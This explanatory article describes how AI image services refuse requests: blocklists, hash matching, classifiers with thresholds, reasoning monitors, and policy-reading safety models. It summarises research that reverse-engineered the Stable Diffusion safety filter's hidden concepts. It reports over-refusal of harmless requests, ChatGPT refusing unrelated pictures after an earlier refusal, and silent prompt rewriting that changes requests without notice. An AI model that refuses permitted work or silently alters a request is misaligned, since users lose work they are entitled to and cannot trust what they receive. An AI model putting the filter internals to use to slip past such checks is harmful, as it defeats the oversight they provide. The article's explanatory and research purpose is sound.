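# Refusals by AI image generators: fixed rules, learned behaviour, and whether users can argue past them

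## What happens when an image generator says no?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many people use one through a chat service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. OpenAI says people make 4 billion images a week with its products, according to the Mediasat news report *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

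All of these services refuse some requests. A refusal is any case where the system declines to give the user the requested picture, whichever part made the decision. An image service runs several programs, called layers, in sequence, and more than one of them can stop or change a request.

Providers refuse requests for overlapping reasons. One is that some pictures are illegal. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), when a user uploads known child sexual abuse material, the company reports it to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, and bans the account. (A system card describes a product's risks and the developer's safeguards. This one covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025.) Other pictures could hurt somebody whether or not they are legal, and OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit harassment, the promotion of self-harm and weapons development,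 among other things. Copyright is another reason. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on an earlier generator, describes a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist, which the company added after concern among artists.

The role of reputation is harder to document, but a company can be embarrassed both by offensive pictures and by refusing the wrong requests. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* warn developers that the model could produce offensive or insensitive pictures. *OVERT* (2025), a study of needless refusals, cites reports that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

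### How words become a picture

The image model is the layer that makes the picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of images paired with text. DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023 and retired in May 2026, learned from images and their captions, some publicly available and some licensed. Given enough of these pairs, a model learns patterns such as which shapes tend to go with the word "cavalry" or how smoke changes the light behind it. OpenAI said its 2025 model had learned how images relate to language and to each other.

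Image generators commonly use one of two methods to turn those regularities into a new picture. A diffusion model, such as DALL·E 3, starts from random visual noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. An autoregressive model, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, builds the picture out of small units called tokens. It predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens already in place, much as a chat model predicts the next word. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, some of the company's earlier models used 1,056 tokens for a medium-quality square picture and 4,160 for a high-quality one.

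Neither procedure compares the picture with a list of rules. Training can make a model bad at drawing certain things, or less likely to draw them, but the other layers do most of the checking of requests against a policy.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a history teacher asks ChatGPT to draw the Battle of Waterloo, with wounded men on the field, for a class of fourteen-year-olds. OpenAI's published policy appears to permit this. The 2025 addendum generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, and aims to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent imagery only in certain contexts. Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), an essay from inside OpenAI, presented that launch as a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm. The content policy of Adobe, which makes design software,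 also allows for violence in documentary or educational material. Still, the request involves weapons, injury and death, which safety systems are designed to detect. A pupil who made the same request might get a different answer, because OpenAI applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18.

The request first reaches the chat model, the language model that the teacher is talking to. The chat model can call the image generator as a tool, or it can reply in text without calling it.

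If it does call the tool, it usually writes a new prompt instead of passing on the teacher's own words. This is called prompt rewriting, and its usual purpose is to improve the picture. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf becomes three sentences, which specify that the otter is wearing the scarf and add that both animals are "cute and friendly". A rewrite of the teacher's prompt might likewise add a grey sky and an oil-painting style to the battle.

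OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version released in September 2026, describes two checks that the service makes before it starts drawing. First, a language model tests the request against policy, and the service refuses at once if the request fails. (OpenAI does not specify whether this is the same model that talks to the user.) A request that passes goes on to the image system, where a reasoning monitor, a separate model trained to reason about a content policy and block whatever breaks it, examines all the text and any uploaded pictures that the image model is about to receive. If the monitor finds a violation, the image model never runs.

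Otherwise the image model draws the battle, but before the teacher sees the picture, the monitor inspects it and can block it too. This further check exists because an innocent prompt can produce a picture that breaks the rules. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally made suggestive images from prompts as bland as a person enjoying a picnic in a park.

Developers who build their own products can send a prompt directly to OpenAI's image model, with no chat model in between. Like OpenAI, Google runs checks both before and after an image is generated. It gives developers one signal when a safety filter blocks a prompt to Gemini's image models and a different one when a filter blocks the image.

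### What the user sees

If the teacher does not get the picture, one of four things happens.

The chat model may write a refusal in ordinary sentences, perhaps giving a reason or offering a tamer scene, and the teacher can reply.

The teacher may instead get an error because a check stopped the request before the image model ran. A developer using OpenAI's service directly receives the code "moderation_blocked". The error may also give the stage at which the block occurred, in this case "input", and a broad category such as violence. OpenAI does not disclose the finer labels or the scores. It also advises developers to show their own users a generic message, so a user may learn only that the request did not meet safety requirements.

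The third outcome is a picture that differs from the request without any notice to the user, which makes the change easy to miss. DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts partly to enforce policy, removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. In its system card's examples, Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became "a political leader" doing so, and LeBron James riding in the Kentucky Derby became "a professional basketball player". A more recent method is the safe completion, a trained response that turns a disallowed request into an allowed picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes it in the product's "thinking mode", where the system reasons about a request before drawing. With this method, the teacher might receive a picture of smoke, flags and horses, with nobody hurt.

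An unexpected picture is weak evidence of a refusal, because prompt rewriting can go wrong for reasons unrelated to policy violations. The DALL·E 3 system card shows a prompt about a kingdom of tiny potato kings to which the chat model had added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman. The additions were a side effect of OpenAI's attempt to make pictures of people more diverse.

Finally, the service may make the picture and then withhold it. The developer gets almost the same error as the earlier one, except that the stage is given as "output". In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes asking for six images and receiving only a message that the safety system had rejected the request. The user adds that other requests return fewer images than requested, with no error explaining why.

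### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Many checks on prompts and pictures rely on a classifier, a trained model that scores a text or image for categories such as nudity or violence. OpenAI offers developers a free one that scores each category from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning more confidence that the category applies. The example in the documentation is close to the teacher's case: a single frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence.

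A classifier's score does not block an image by itself. OpenAI tells developers to treat the score as a signal and apply their own policy. Services usually turn it into a decision by setting a threshold and blocking images that reach it. A service with a threshold of 0.7 would block an image that scores 0.85, while a service using the same classifier with a threshold of 0.9 would allow it.

Any threshold produces some mistakes. Recall is the share of real violations that a check catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. A stricter threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes the same tradeoff for Imagen, where blocking only high-risk material reduces the number of blocked requests but might let more objectionable content through.

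One of OpenAI's classifiers shows the drawback of a cautious setting. In 2025 the company did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise them, and it tuned that classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set with 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children, recall was 0.97 and precision 0.80. This means the classifier found roughly 1,080 of those pictures, missed about 30, and wrongly labelled about 270 others as children. OpenAI mentions young-looking adults as a typical error. Few people would object to that balance where the safety of children is at stake, but a violence check with the same balance would block many pictures of battles that history teachers could legitimately use.

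An over-refusal occurs when a system refuses a request that the provider's own policy allows. Blocking the Waterloo picture would probably count as one. *OVERT* measures the problem with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. It also includes 1,785 unsafe prompts, which are needed because a generator with no safeguards would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

### Two questions about any refusal

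People often ask whether a refusal is "hard-coded", but the word combines two questions. The first is whether people wrote the decision down as a rule or a model learned it from data. The second is whether the user can change the result by explaining what the picture is for. These questions are separate, though it is easy to assume that written rules are rigid and learned behaviour is flexible.

An image classifier shows that learned behaviour can also be fixed. It learns from examples which pictures count as violent, but once someone has set the threshold, every picture goes through the same calculation. A frame from a war film gets the same score whether a teacher or a bully submits it. A classifier that reads prompts is a little less simple, because a user's explanation is part of the text it scores. Adding "for a history lesson" may raise or lower the score, but the classifier doesn't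 assess whether a history lesson is a good reason to show wounded men.

A fixed check applies the same procedure and cut-off to every request, regardless of the user's reasons. Some fixed checks are written, such as a blocklist, a list of words or names that trigger a refusal when they appear in a prompt. Others are learned, such as the classifier with its threshold. Developers can sometimes loosen a fixed check by changing its settings. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, a help page from another maker of image models, describes a strictness setting that runs from 0, the strictest, to 5. Users cannot change the setting by explaining their request in the prompt.

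A trained judgement is a decision by a language or multimodal model that reads a request in context and has learned how to apply a policy. The chat model is the clearest example because it can read the whole conversation, including the remark about the class. The reasoning monitor also makes trained judgements. People wrote its policy, and it learned how to apply that policy in training.

The monitor can consider a user's reasons only if it receives them. OpenAI describes it as trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, but before an image is generated, it checks the text and images supplied to the image tool. If the chat model rewrites the prompt without mentioning the classroom, the monitor may see only a description of wounded soldiers.

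A layer's position also doesn't show which kind of decision it makes. In April 2026, OpenAI said that safety classifiers performed the first policy check, before a request reached the image model. By September, it attributed the same check to a language model in its system card. A teacher who sent the Waterloo request in both months could have been refused at the same point each time, apparently by a fixed check in April and a trained judgement in September.

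## Which checks are fixed, and how do they decide?

Image services use four main kinds of fixed check: blocklists, fingerprint matching, product switches, and classifiers with a set threshold. A user cannot argue past any of them, but they work and fail in different ways.

### Blocklists

A blocklist is the simplest kind of fixed check. It runs quickly, takes little computing power, and lets a company add words or names as soon as a problem appears. OpenAI kept blocklists in several categories for DALL·E 3. In a trial with early users that covered more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, and OpenAI responded partly by adding names to its list. Some of those figures had appeared even though nobody had named them. A list of names cannot prevent that, so OpenAI also added a classifier that checks finished images.

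A blocklist's main weakness is that most words have innocent uses. In March 2023, fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest, made with the image generator Midjourney, spread on social media, and the company blocked the word "arrest". The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* pointed out that this also blocked legitimate requests. A history teacher who asked for a picture of Louis XVI's arrest at Varennes would have been refused just like someone faking a news photograph.

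Two months later Midjourney announced a replacement, an AI moderator that reads words in context. Users could object to the result of its quick first scan, and a more powerful model would then review the prompt. Because that review was expensive, Midjourney allowed 25 objections a day, not counting successful ones. It is unclear whether Midjourney kept any word list after the change. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes Midjourney as banning certain words in prompts, while Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* mention only that the company blocks some text and images automatically.

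Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, shows how crude phrase blocking can be. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the tool made violent and sexual pictures, including violent scenes related to abortion rights. Within days it was refusing the phrases "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a slang reference to cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that it also refused the misspelling "pro choce". Microsoft did not explain the mechanism, but refusals tied to particular phrases suggest a blocklist. If so, either somebody added the misspelling by hand or the software accepted near matches. Either method would block a request for a campaign poster as well as one for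 a violent picture if both contained the phrase.

Blocklists are still in use. Google's *Safety settings*, its current guide for developers using Gemini models, lists "blocklist" among the error codes for a blocked input.

### Fingerprints of known images

Word lists can't check uploaded photographs, so to catch child sexual abuse material, services compare uploads with a database of images that investigators have already identified. They can do this with hashes, also called fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from each image. The service computes the upload's hash and searches the database for a match. Some hashes match only identical files, while perceptual hashes can also match resized or compressed copies.

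OpenAI checks every uploaded image with Safer, a matching tool from the child-protection non-profit Thorn. When a match is confirmed, OpenAI reports it to NCMEC and bans the account. Known abuse images can also turn up in training data. Black Forest Labs works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove them from its training data, according to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026).

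Matching requires little interpretation because somebody has already examined the original image. But it cannot find images that are missing from the database, including any new picture an image generator makes. OpenAI therefore also runs a classifier from Thorn on uploads and generated pictures to find abuse material with no fingerprint in the database.

### Product switches

A product switch turns off a whole category of pictures, either for everybody or for one group of users. According to Google, its Imagen models let developers allow people of all ages, allow only adults, or exclude people and faces. Under the last setting, a picture of the Battle of Waterloo could not have included soldiers. These settings are now mostly of historical interest, since Google's *ImagenSafetySettings interface* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date and directed developers to the company's Gemini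 image models instead.

The ban on editing photographs of children, which OpenAI introduced with its 2025 image generator, was also an all-or-nothing rule. It covered even harmless edits, such as brightening a birthday photograph. Users could still generate photorealistic images of children from text descriptions, subject to the company's other rules. OpenAI presented the ban as a launch decision that it would reconsider.

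Age limits are partly fixed. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its products, and it adds protections against self-harm and extremist material for users it believes are under 18. It enforces the limits for teenagers through the same layers as its other rules, including the chat model, but a teenager cannot change the decision to apply the stricter rules by describing a homework assignment.

Companies also use fixed rules to block topics they would rather avoid. Before the 2024 US election, Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, told users that he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech, and that the company would "put our foot down on it a bit". When GZERO Media asked Midjourney for a picture of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands, it got an error message that mentioned an "AI moderator", according to its article *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Since the request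 was harmless, the company seems to have decided in advance to block the whole category, even if a trained model enforced that decision.

A switch needs some way to recognise its category. "No people" may be a single line in the settings, but the service still has to work out whether a picture contains a person, usually with a classifier.

### The early Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. Its original safety checker is old now, but it is a useful example because anyone could read its code. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used that code to work out how the checker in version 1.4 made its decisions.

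After Stable Diffusion had made a picture, a separate model called CLIP converted the picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI had trained CLIP on images and captions, so that a picture and a phrase describing it would get vectors pointing in similar directions. The checker came with 17 stored vectors, each made from a phrase for some kind of unwanted content. It compared the picture's vector with each of them using a measure called cosine similarity. For a picture's vector x and a concept's vector c, the formula is:

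cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ × ‖c‖)

To get x · c, you multiply each number in x by the number in the same position in c and add up the results. ‖x‖ and ‖c‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The checker blacked out the picture if its similarity to any of the 17 concepts was above that concept's own threshold.

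This invented example uses vectors of only two numbers (real ones are far longer). Suppose the stored concept is (4, 3) and its threshold is 0.90. A picture with the vector (3, 4) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the checker blocks it. A picture with the vector (5, 12) scores (5 × 4 + 12 × 3) / (13 × 5) = 56/65, or about 0.86, so the user sees it.

The checker also stored three "special care" concepts. If a picture was close to one of these, the checker lowered the thresholds for the other 17. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would also block the second picture.

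The developers published the vectors without the phrases behind them, to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content, and the three special care concepts referred to children. None concerned violence, so the checker was not designed to stop violent images, such as a bloody picture of Waterloo.

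When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The difference arose because CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts, not because anyone had written a rule about him. Explaining the request would not have helped, because the checker never received the prompt.

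### How OpenAI trained a classifier for racy images

The Stable Diffusion checker relied on what CLIP had already learned. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a small model to turn the encoder's output into a score for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual content. Training that model required a large set of correctly labelled pictures, which was hard to get.

OpenAI first labelled pictures by their prompts. A text classifier sorted the prompts into safe and unsafe, and each picture got its prompt's label. But an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture, so the training data included harmless pictures labelled as unsafe, which made the image classifier worse.

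To correct the labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft image-analysis service that gives each picture a score estimating how likely it is to be racy. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no answers unreliable, so it ranked the pictures by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, and used the results to choose its own cut-off for relabelling the rest of a much larger collection.

Pictures that are harmless except for one small area were another difficulty. OpenAI gathered 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy pictures, then pasted a racy picture over a fifth of each non-racy one. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect pasted rectangles, so OpenAI also made matching examples in which the pasted picture was harmless. The classifier then had to learn from what the pasted picture contained.

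The table below shows how the classifier improved with each change. The hard set consisted of 64 racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area. "Alpha" is OpenAI's name for another test set, and also for its trial with early users. The false alarms were measured on a third set.

| Change to the classifier | Hard pictures caught, out of 64 | Racy pictures caught, alpha set | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged |
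|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels mostly from prompts) | 1 | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Labels corrected with Microsoft's service | 24 | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 31 | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Pasted pictures added | 41 | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three sections of each picture scored | 50 | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels helped the classifier catch more racy pictures on the first two sets and also reduced false alarms on the third. Moving a threshold can't normally do both, since it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The final version still wrongly flagged about one harmless picture in ten. OpenAI does not describe how it chose those pictures, so the rate in ordinary use may have been quite different.

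When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again and use the classifier to steer the new picture away from racy content, so a flag did not always lead to a refusal. OpenAI tested the launch version on prompts chosen to draw out unintended suggestive pictures, and the system produced such pictures 0.7% of the time.

### A deliberately cautious classifier

To enforce its ban on editing photographs of children, OpenAI built a classifier based on one it already used for Sora, its video generator. The classifier gave each uploaded picture one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. If a picture showed both an adult and a child, the correct label was "child".

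On its test set, the classifier labelled about 1,350 pictures "child" (the 1,080 children it correctly identified, divided by its precision of 0.80), and about 270 of those labels were wrong. Most of the 270 pictures showed adults. The classifier gave some other label to about 206 of the 919 photorealistic adults in the test set (a recall of 0.776). It missed only about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people of any age (a recall of 0.99), so it must have labelled at least 186 of the photorealistic adults "child", or about one in five. The other wrong "child" labels must have gone to pictures that were not photorealistic, such as drawings.

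OpenAI chose this balance on purpose. Mistaking an adult for a child stops somebody from editing a holiday photograph, but mistaking a child for an adult could let somebody alter a picture of a real child. A larger share of the "child" labels might be wrong in practice than in the test, because the test set contained more children than adults. If people uploaded 900 photographs of adults and 100 of children, and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 97 of the children but also flag about 180 adults, so most of its "child" labels would be wrong.

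### Who can change the settings?

Several companies let customers adjust how strict the checks are. These customers are usually developers building a product, not the people who type the prompts. OpenAI offers developers a "moderation" setting with two values. The default, "auto", applies standard filtering, which aims to limit some kinds of material that may be unsuitable for young people. The other, "low", is less restrictive. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds behind these values or say which layers they affect. Its recent image services use a reasoning monitor alongside classifiers, so "low" may do more than change a threshold.

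Google gives developers finer control, with separate thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each, developers can block anything rated low or above, medium or above, or only high, or turn the filter off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists the company's current image models, known as Nano Banana, among those covered. These filters are off by default in recent Gemini models because Google considers the models' own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Developers cannot turn off the built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

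What a threshold blocks also depends on what the rating measures. According to one of Google's guides, the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. The other guide describes ratings for both probability and severity, and gives historical discussions of violence as an example of content with low probability but high severity. The Waterloo picture might therefore pass a probability check but fail a severity check, even with both thresholds set to "medium".

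Other companies give developers different amounts of control. Black Forest Labs sets its filter to 2 by default on a strictness scale from 0 to 5, and advises developers to try a higher number if the filter blocks content that is appropriate for their purpose. Stability AI lets customers ask to use their own safeguards instead of its default ones. Bria, another image company, leaves moderation off until the developer turns it on, according to its *Content Moderation*. Midjourney offers developers no access, with rare exceptions.

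With adjustable settings, a picture's purpose can matter, but a person has to consider it beforehand. A publisher of history textbooks might choose a looser setting because its books need battle scenes.

Developers have more freedom when they can download a model and run it on their own computers. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its downloadable models, and the licences for the most capable of these models require developers to use the filters. But developers run the filters themselves, so the company has to rely on the licence to make sure they keep them switched on.

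## Which refusals come from models trained to judge?

Refusals based on trained judgement come from the chat model and from separate models that check requests and pictures against a policy. Unlike the fixed checks, these models can consider a picture's purpose.

### How a chat model learns to decline

A chat model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it to behave in particular ways, including refusing some requests, in a stage called post-training. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in 2025, it described the chat model as the first line of defence. Because of its safety training, the chat model could decline to start the image generator.

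According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company now trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies and has them reason about what is safe, an approach called deliberative alignment. If such a model declines to draw the Battle of Waterloo, it may be applying a rule about violence that OpenAI wrote and the model learned in training.

### Why the same request can get two answers

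A chat model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first few words happen to be an apology, the rest will probably be a refusal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 30% chance of refusing the Waterloo request and the teacher tries it in five new conversations. The chance of getting the same answer all five times is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%, so the teacher will probably see both outcomes. If the chance of refusal were 2%, the teacher would see both outcomes only about 10% of the time. Borderline requests should therefore get the least consistent answers.

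Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect in four small text models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of them did. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and partly to inconsistent labelling.

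The consistency of the answers depended heavily on the subject of the request. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to each request got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that models' answers vary when it is unclear what counts as harm. The exact figures may not apply to the much larger models behind image services, but those models also generate their refusals token by token.

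Image services give inconsistent answers. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini to transform photographs, sending each request five times under identical conditions. GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Gemini refused less often and was more consistent. Requests containing "gay" also drew more refusals than requests containing "straight".

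A consistent refusal can still be a mistake. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. Google's model refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". It was much stricter than OpenAI's model in this test but more permissive in the other study, so a ranking based on one kind of request may not hold for another.

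The chat model may not cause all of this variation. Each attempt can also produce a different rewrite and a different picture, and either may change the result of a later check, even a fixed one. Similarly, the early Stable Diffusion checker blocked only some of the pictures of Donald Trump.

### One refusal can lead to another

A chat model also takes account of what came earlier in the conversation. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested how much this matters in ChatGPT. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing, asked ChatGPT to remove the text, and then asked for a new picture of the same room. After ChatGPT refused both requests, DeVilling asked for four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In 10 conversations that began without the photograph,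 it refused none of the 40 requests. It wrote a short computer program in every conversation, so only picture requests were affected.

ChatGPT sometimes offered to draw a new version of the room, then refused when the user accepted. In 13 of the 30 conversations, it told DeVilling that the new request was harmless and that the earlier ones had caused the refusal. That explanation fits the numbers, but a chat model may not have information about why another layer blocked a picture.

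The experiment does not establish the cause. The 10 comparison conversations contained neither a refusal nor an uploaded photograph, so the earlier refusals may have influenced the chat model, or the service may have kept passing the photograph to a later check. DeVilling reports the behaviour and makes no claim about how the system works internally.

### When the chat model changes the request

The language model GPT-4 wrote DALL·E 3's prompts, including the one that replaced Kim Jong-un's name with "a political leader". When the service rewrites a prompt this way, it refuses part of the request without telling the user.

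OpenAI tested the finished system on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one. Only some of those pictures were partial refusals, because many of the prompts did not explicitly ask for a public figure. Users who received a partial refusal got no error message.

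GPT-4 followed written instructions when it rewrote prompts. OpenAI adjusted those instructions so that GPT-4 would describe people in more varied ways, and also tried adding a second language model to revise GPT-4's prompts. On an internal test of how well the prompts met OpenAI's aims, the best combination scored 77.1 and the adjusted instructions alone scored 64.0, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. GPT-4 had the same adjusted instructions in both cases, so the written rule alone had not made it vary its descriptions as fully as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI still launched with only the instructions, partly to avoid extra delay.

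### A study of 4,800 farm pictures

Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, measured how far DALL·E 3's rewriting of prompts could move a picture away from the request. They asked for pictures of dairy farms and pig farms in three ways: with a plain request, by asking for a "typical" farm, and by asking for an accurate picture of what most such farms look like. Each request named either no country or one of three. They sent every request with and without a sentence, suggested in OpenAI's documentation, asking the system to leave the prompt alone. They generated 100 pictures from each of the resulting 48 prompts.

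GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sorted the pictures into outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and unclear cases. The first author then checked every classification by hand and corrected 4.8% of them. The table gives the results for requests that named no country.

| Request | Farm | Normal rewriting | After asking for no rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Dairy | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| Plain | Pig | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
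| "Typical" | Dairy | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
| "Typical" | Pig | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| Accurate | Dairy | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors |
| Accurate | Pig | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors |

The rewritten prompts explain most of the difference. "A dairy farm" became a description of healthy cows grazing under a clear blue sky. For the plain and "typical" requests, the added sentence almost always stopped the rewriting, and the pictures then showed animals indoors. For the "accurate" requests, it didn't stop the rewriting, and most of the animals were still shown outside. The image model could draw an indoor farm, but the prompts it received usually didn't describe one.

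Turning off the rewriting made the pictures more accurate for the United States but less accurate for New Zealand. The rewritten prompts put cows on grass almost everywhere. Without rewriting, 4% of the pictures from the plain request for an American dairy farm showed cows on pasture, close to the real figure of under 3%. For New Zealand the figure was 29%, although about 99% of dairy cows there have access to pasture.

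Sheng and colleagues call the result disinformation, which implies intent, but their evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI chose to hide indoor farming. OpenAI has published one set of instructions for the rewriting but not its full guidelines, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pastures came from a rule, from GPT-4's own associations with the word "farm", or from both. The researchers also cite two cases in which ChatGPT refused to draw common intensive farming practices. The system may have treated the subject as sensitive, but two examples cannot establish that. OpenAI has since retired the generator the researchers tested, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* cautions that the measurements may not apply to ChatGPT today.

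Rewriting can also frustrate a user when no sensitive subject is involved. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned 1,891 people to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with automatic rewriting, and gave each person ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. People using DALL·E 3 did better than those using DALL·E 2, but rewriting removed nearly 58% of that advantage, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*. A rewrite may replace details that the user chose to match the picture.

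### How a written policy becomes a verdict

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples. OpenAI points out that the classifier is not given the policy itself, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain the classifier.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Each model takes a written policy and an item to judge, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then returns a verdict. The models handle only text, but OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that also checks generated images.

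ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions for the answer, definitions of key terms, descriptions of what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. (ROOST is an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety.) The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) worked best in early tests. The model can answer with a single digit, with the number of the rule that the item breaks, or with a verdict and a short explanation. Developers can also set how much the model reasons before it answers.

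Suppose a company's policy has two rules. Rule 1 prohibits pictures of wounded people, and rule 2 makes an exception for historical scenes with an educational purpose. The model receives both rules and the teacher's request. It matches the wounded men to rule 1, then matches the real battle and the history class to the two conditions of rule 2, so it returns 0 (no violation). If the company deletes rule 2, the model should return 1 (violation) for the same request without any retraining.

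Real policies draw this kind of distinction. A sample policy for teenagers in the guide allows a request to summarise news about injuries from viral challenges, but prohibits a post that makes one of those challenges sound exciting. Both might name the challenge, so a blocklist could not separate them. To apply the policy, the model has to work out whether the writer is reporting the activity or encouraging it.

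*OmniGuard* (2025), which describes a research model that judges text, images, video and audio, puts the procedure into a formula:

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

Here x is the item and G is the set of written guidelines. The model returns y, a label for whether the item is safe, c, the categories that it violates, and e, an explanation. The upright bar means "given", so the label depends on the guidelines as well as the item. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies the same idea to pictures. Its model first learns what unsafe pictures contain and then learns to reason about policies, so that its label for a picture can change when the policy changes.

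### What the reasoning costs and where it fails

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and cases that human experts had already judged, and rewarding it when its verdict matched theirs. The model therefore learned from the experts' interpretation of the policies as well as from the wording. Where a phrase such as "educational purpose" can be read in more than one way, this training favours the experts' reading.

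Written reasoning takes much more computation than a classifier's score. In some launches before October 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this computation in areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to find material that might be relevant and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes runs the review in the background so users do not have to wait. For images, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

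OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when it launches a product, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. A picture refused in April might therefore be allowed in June because OpenAI has changed the policy, even though the model is the same.

The reasoning is far from reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested several models on multiple policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of the items, and the two downloadable models on 46.3% and 43.6%. The test is severe, because a model that was right 88% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about 53% of the time. Even so, a company that applies many rules to each request has many chances to make a mistake.

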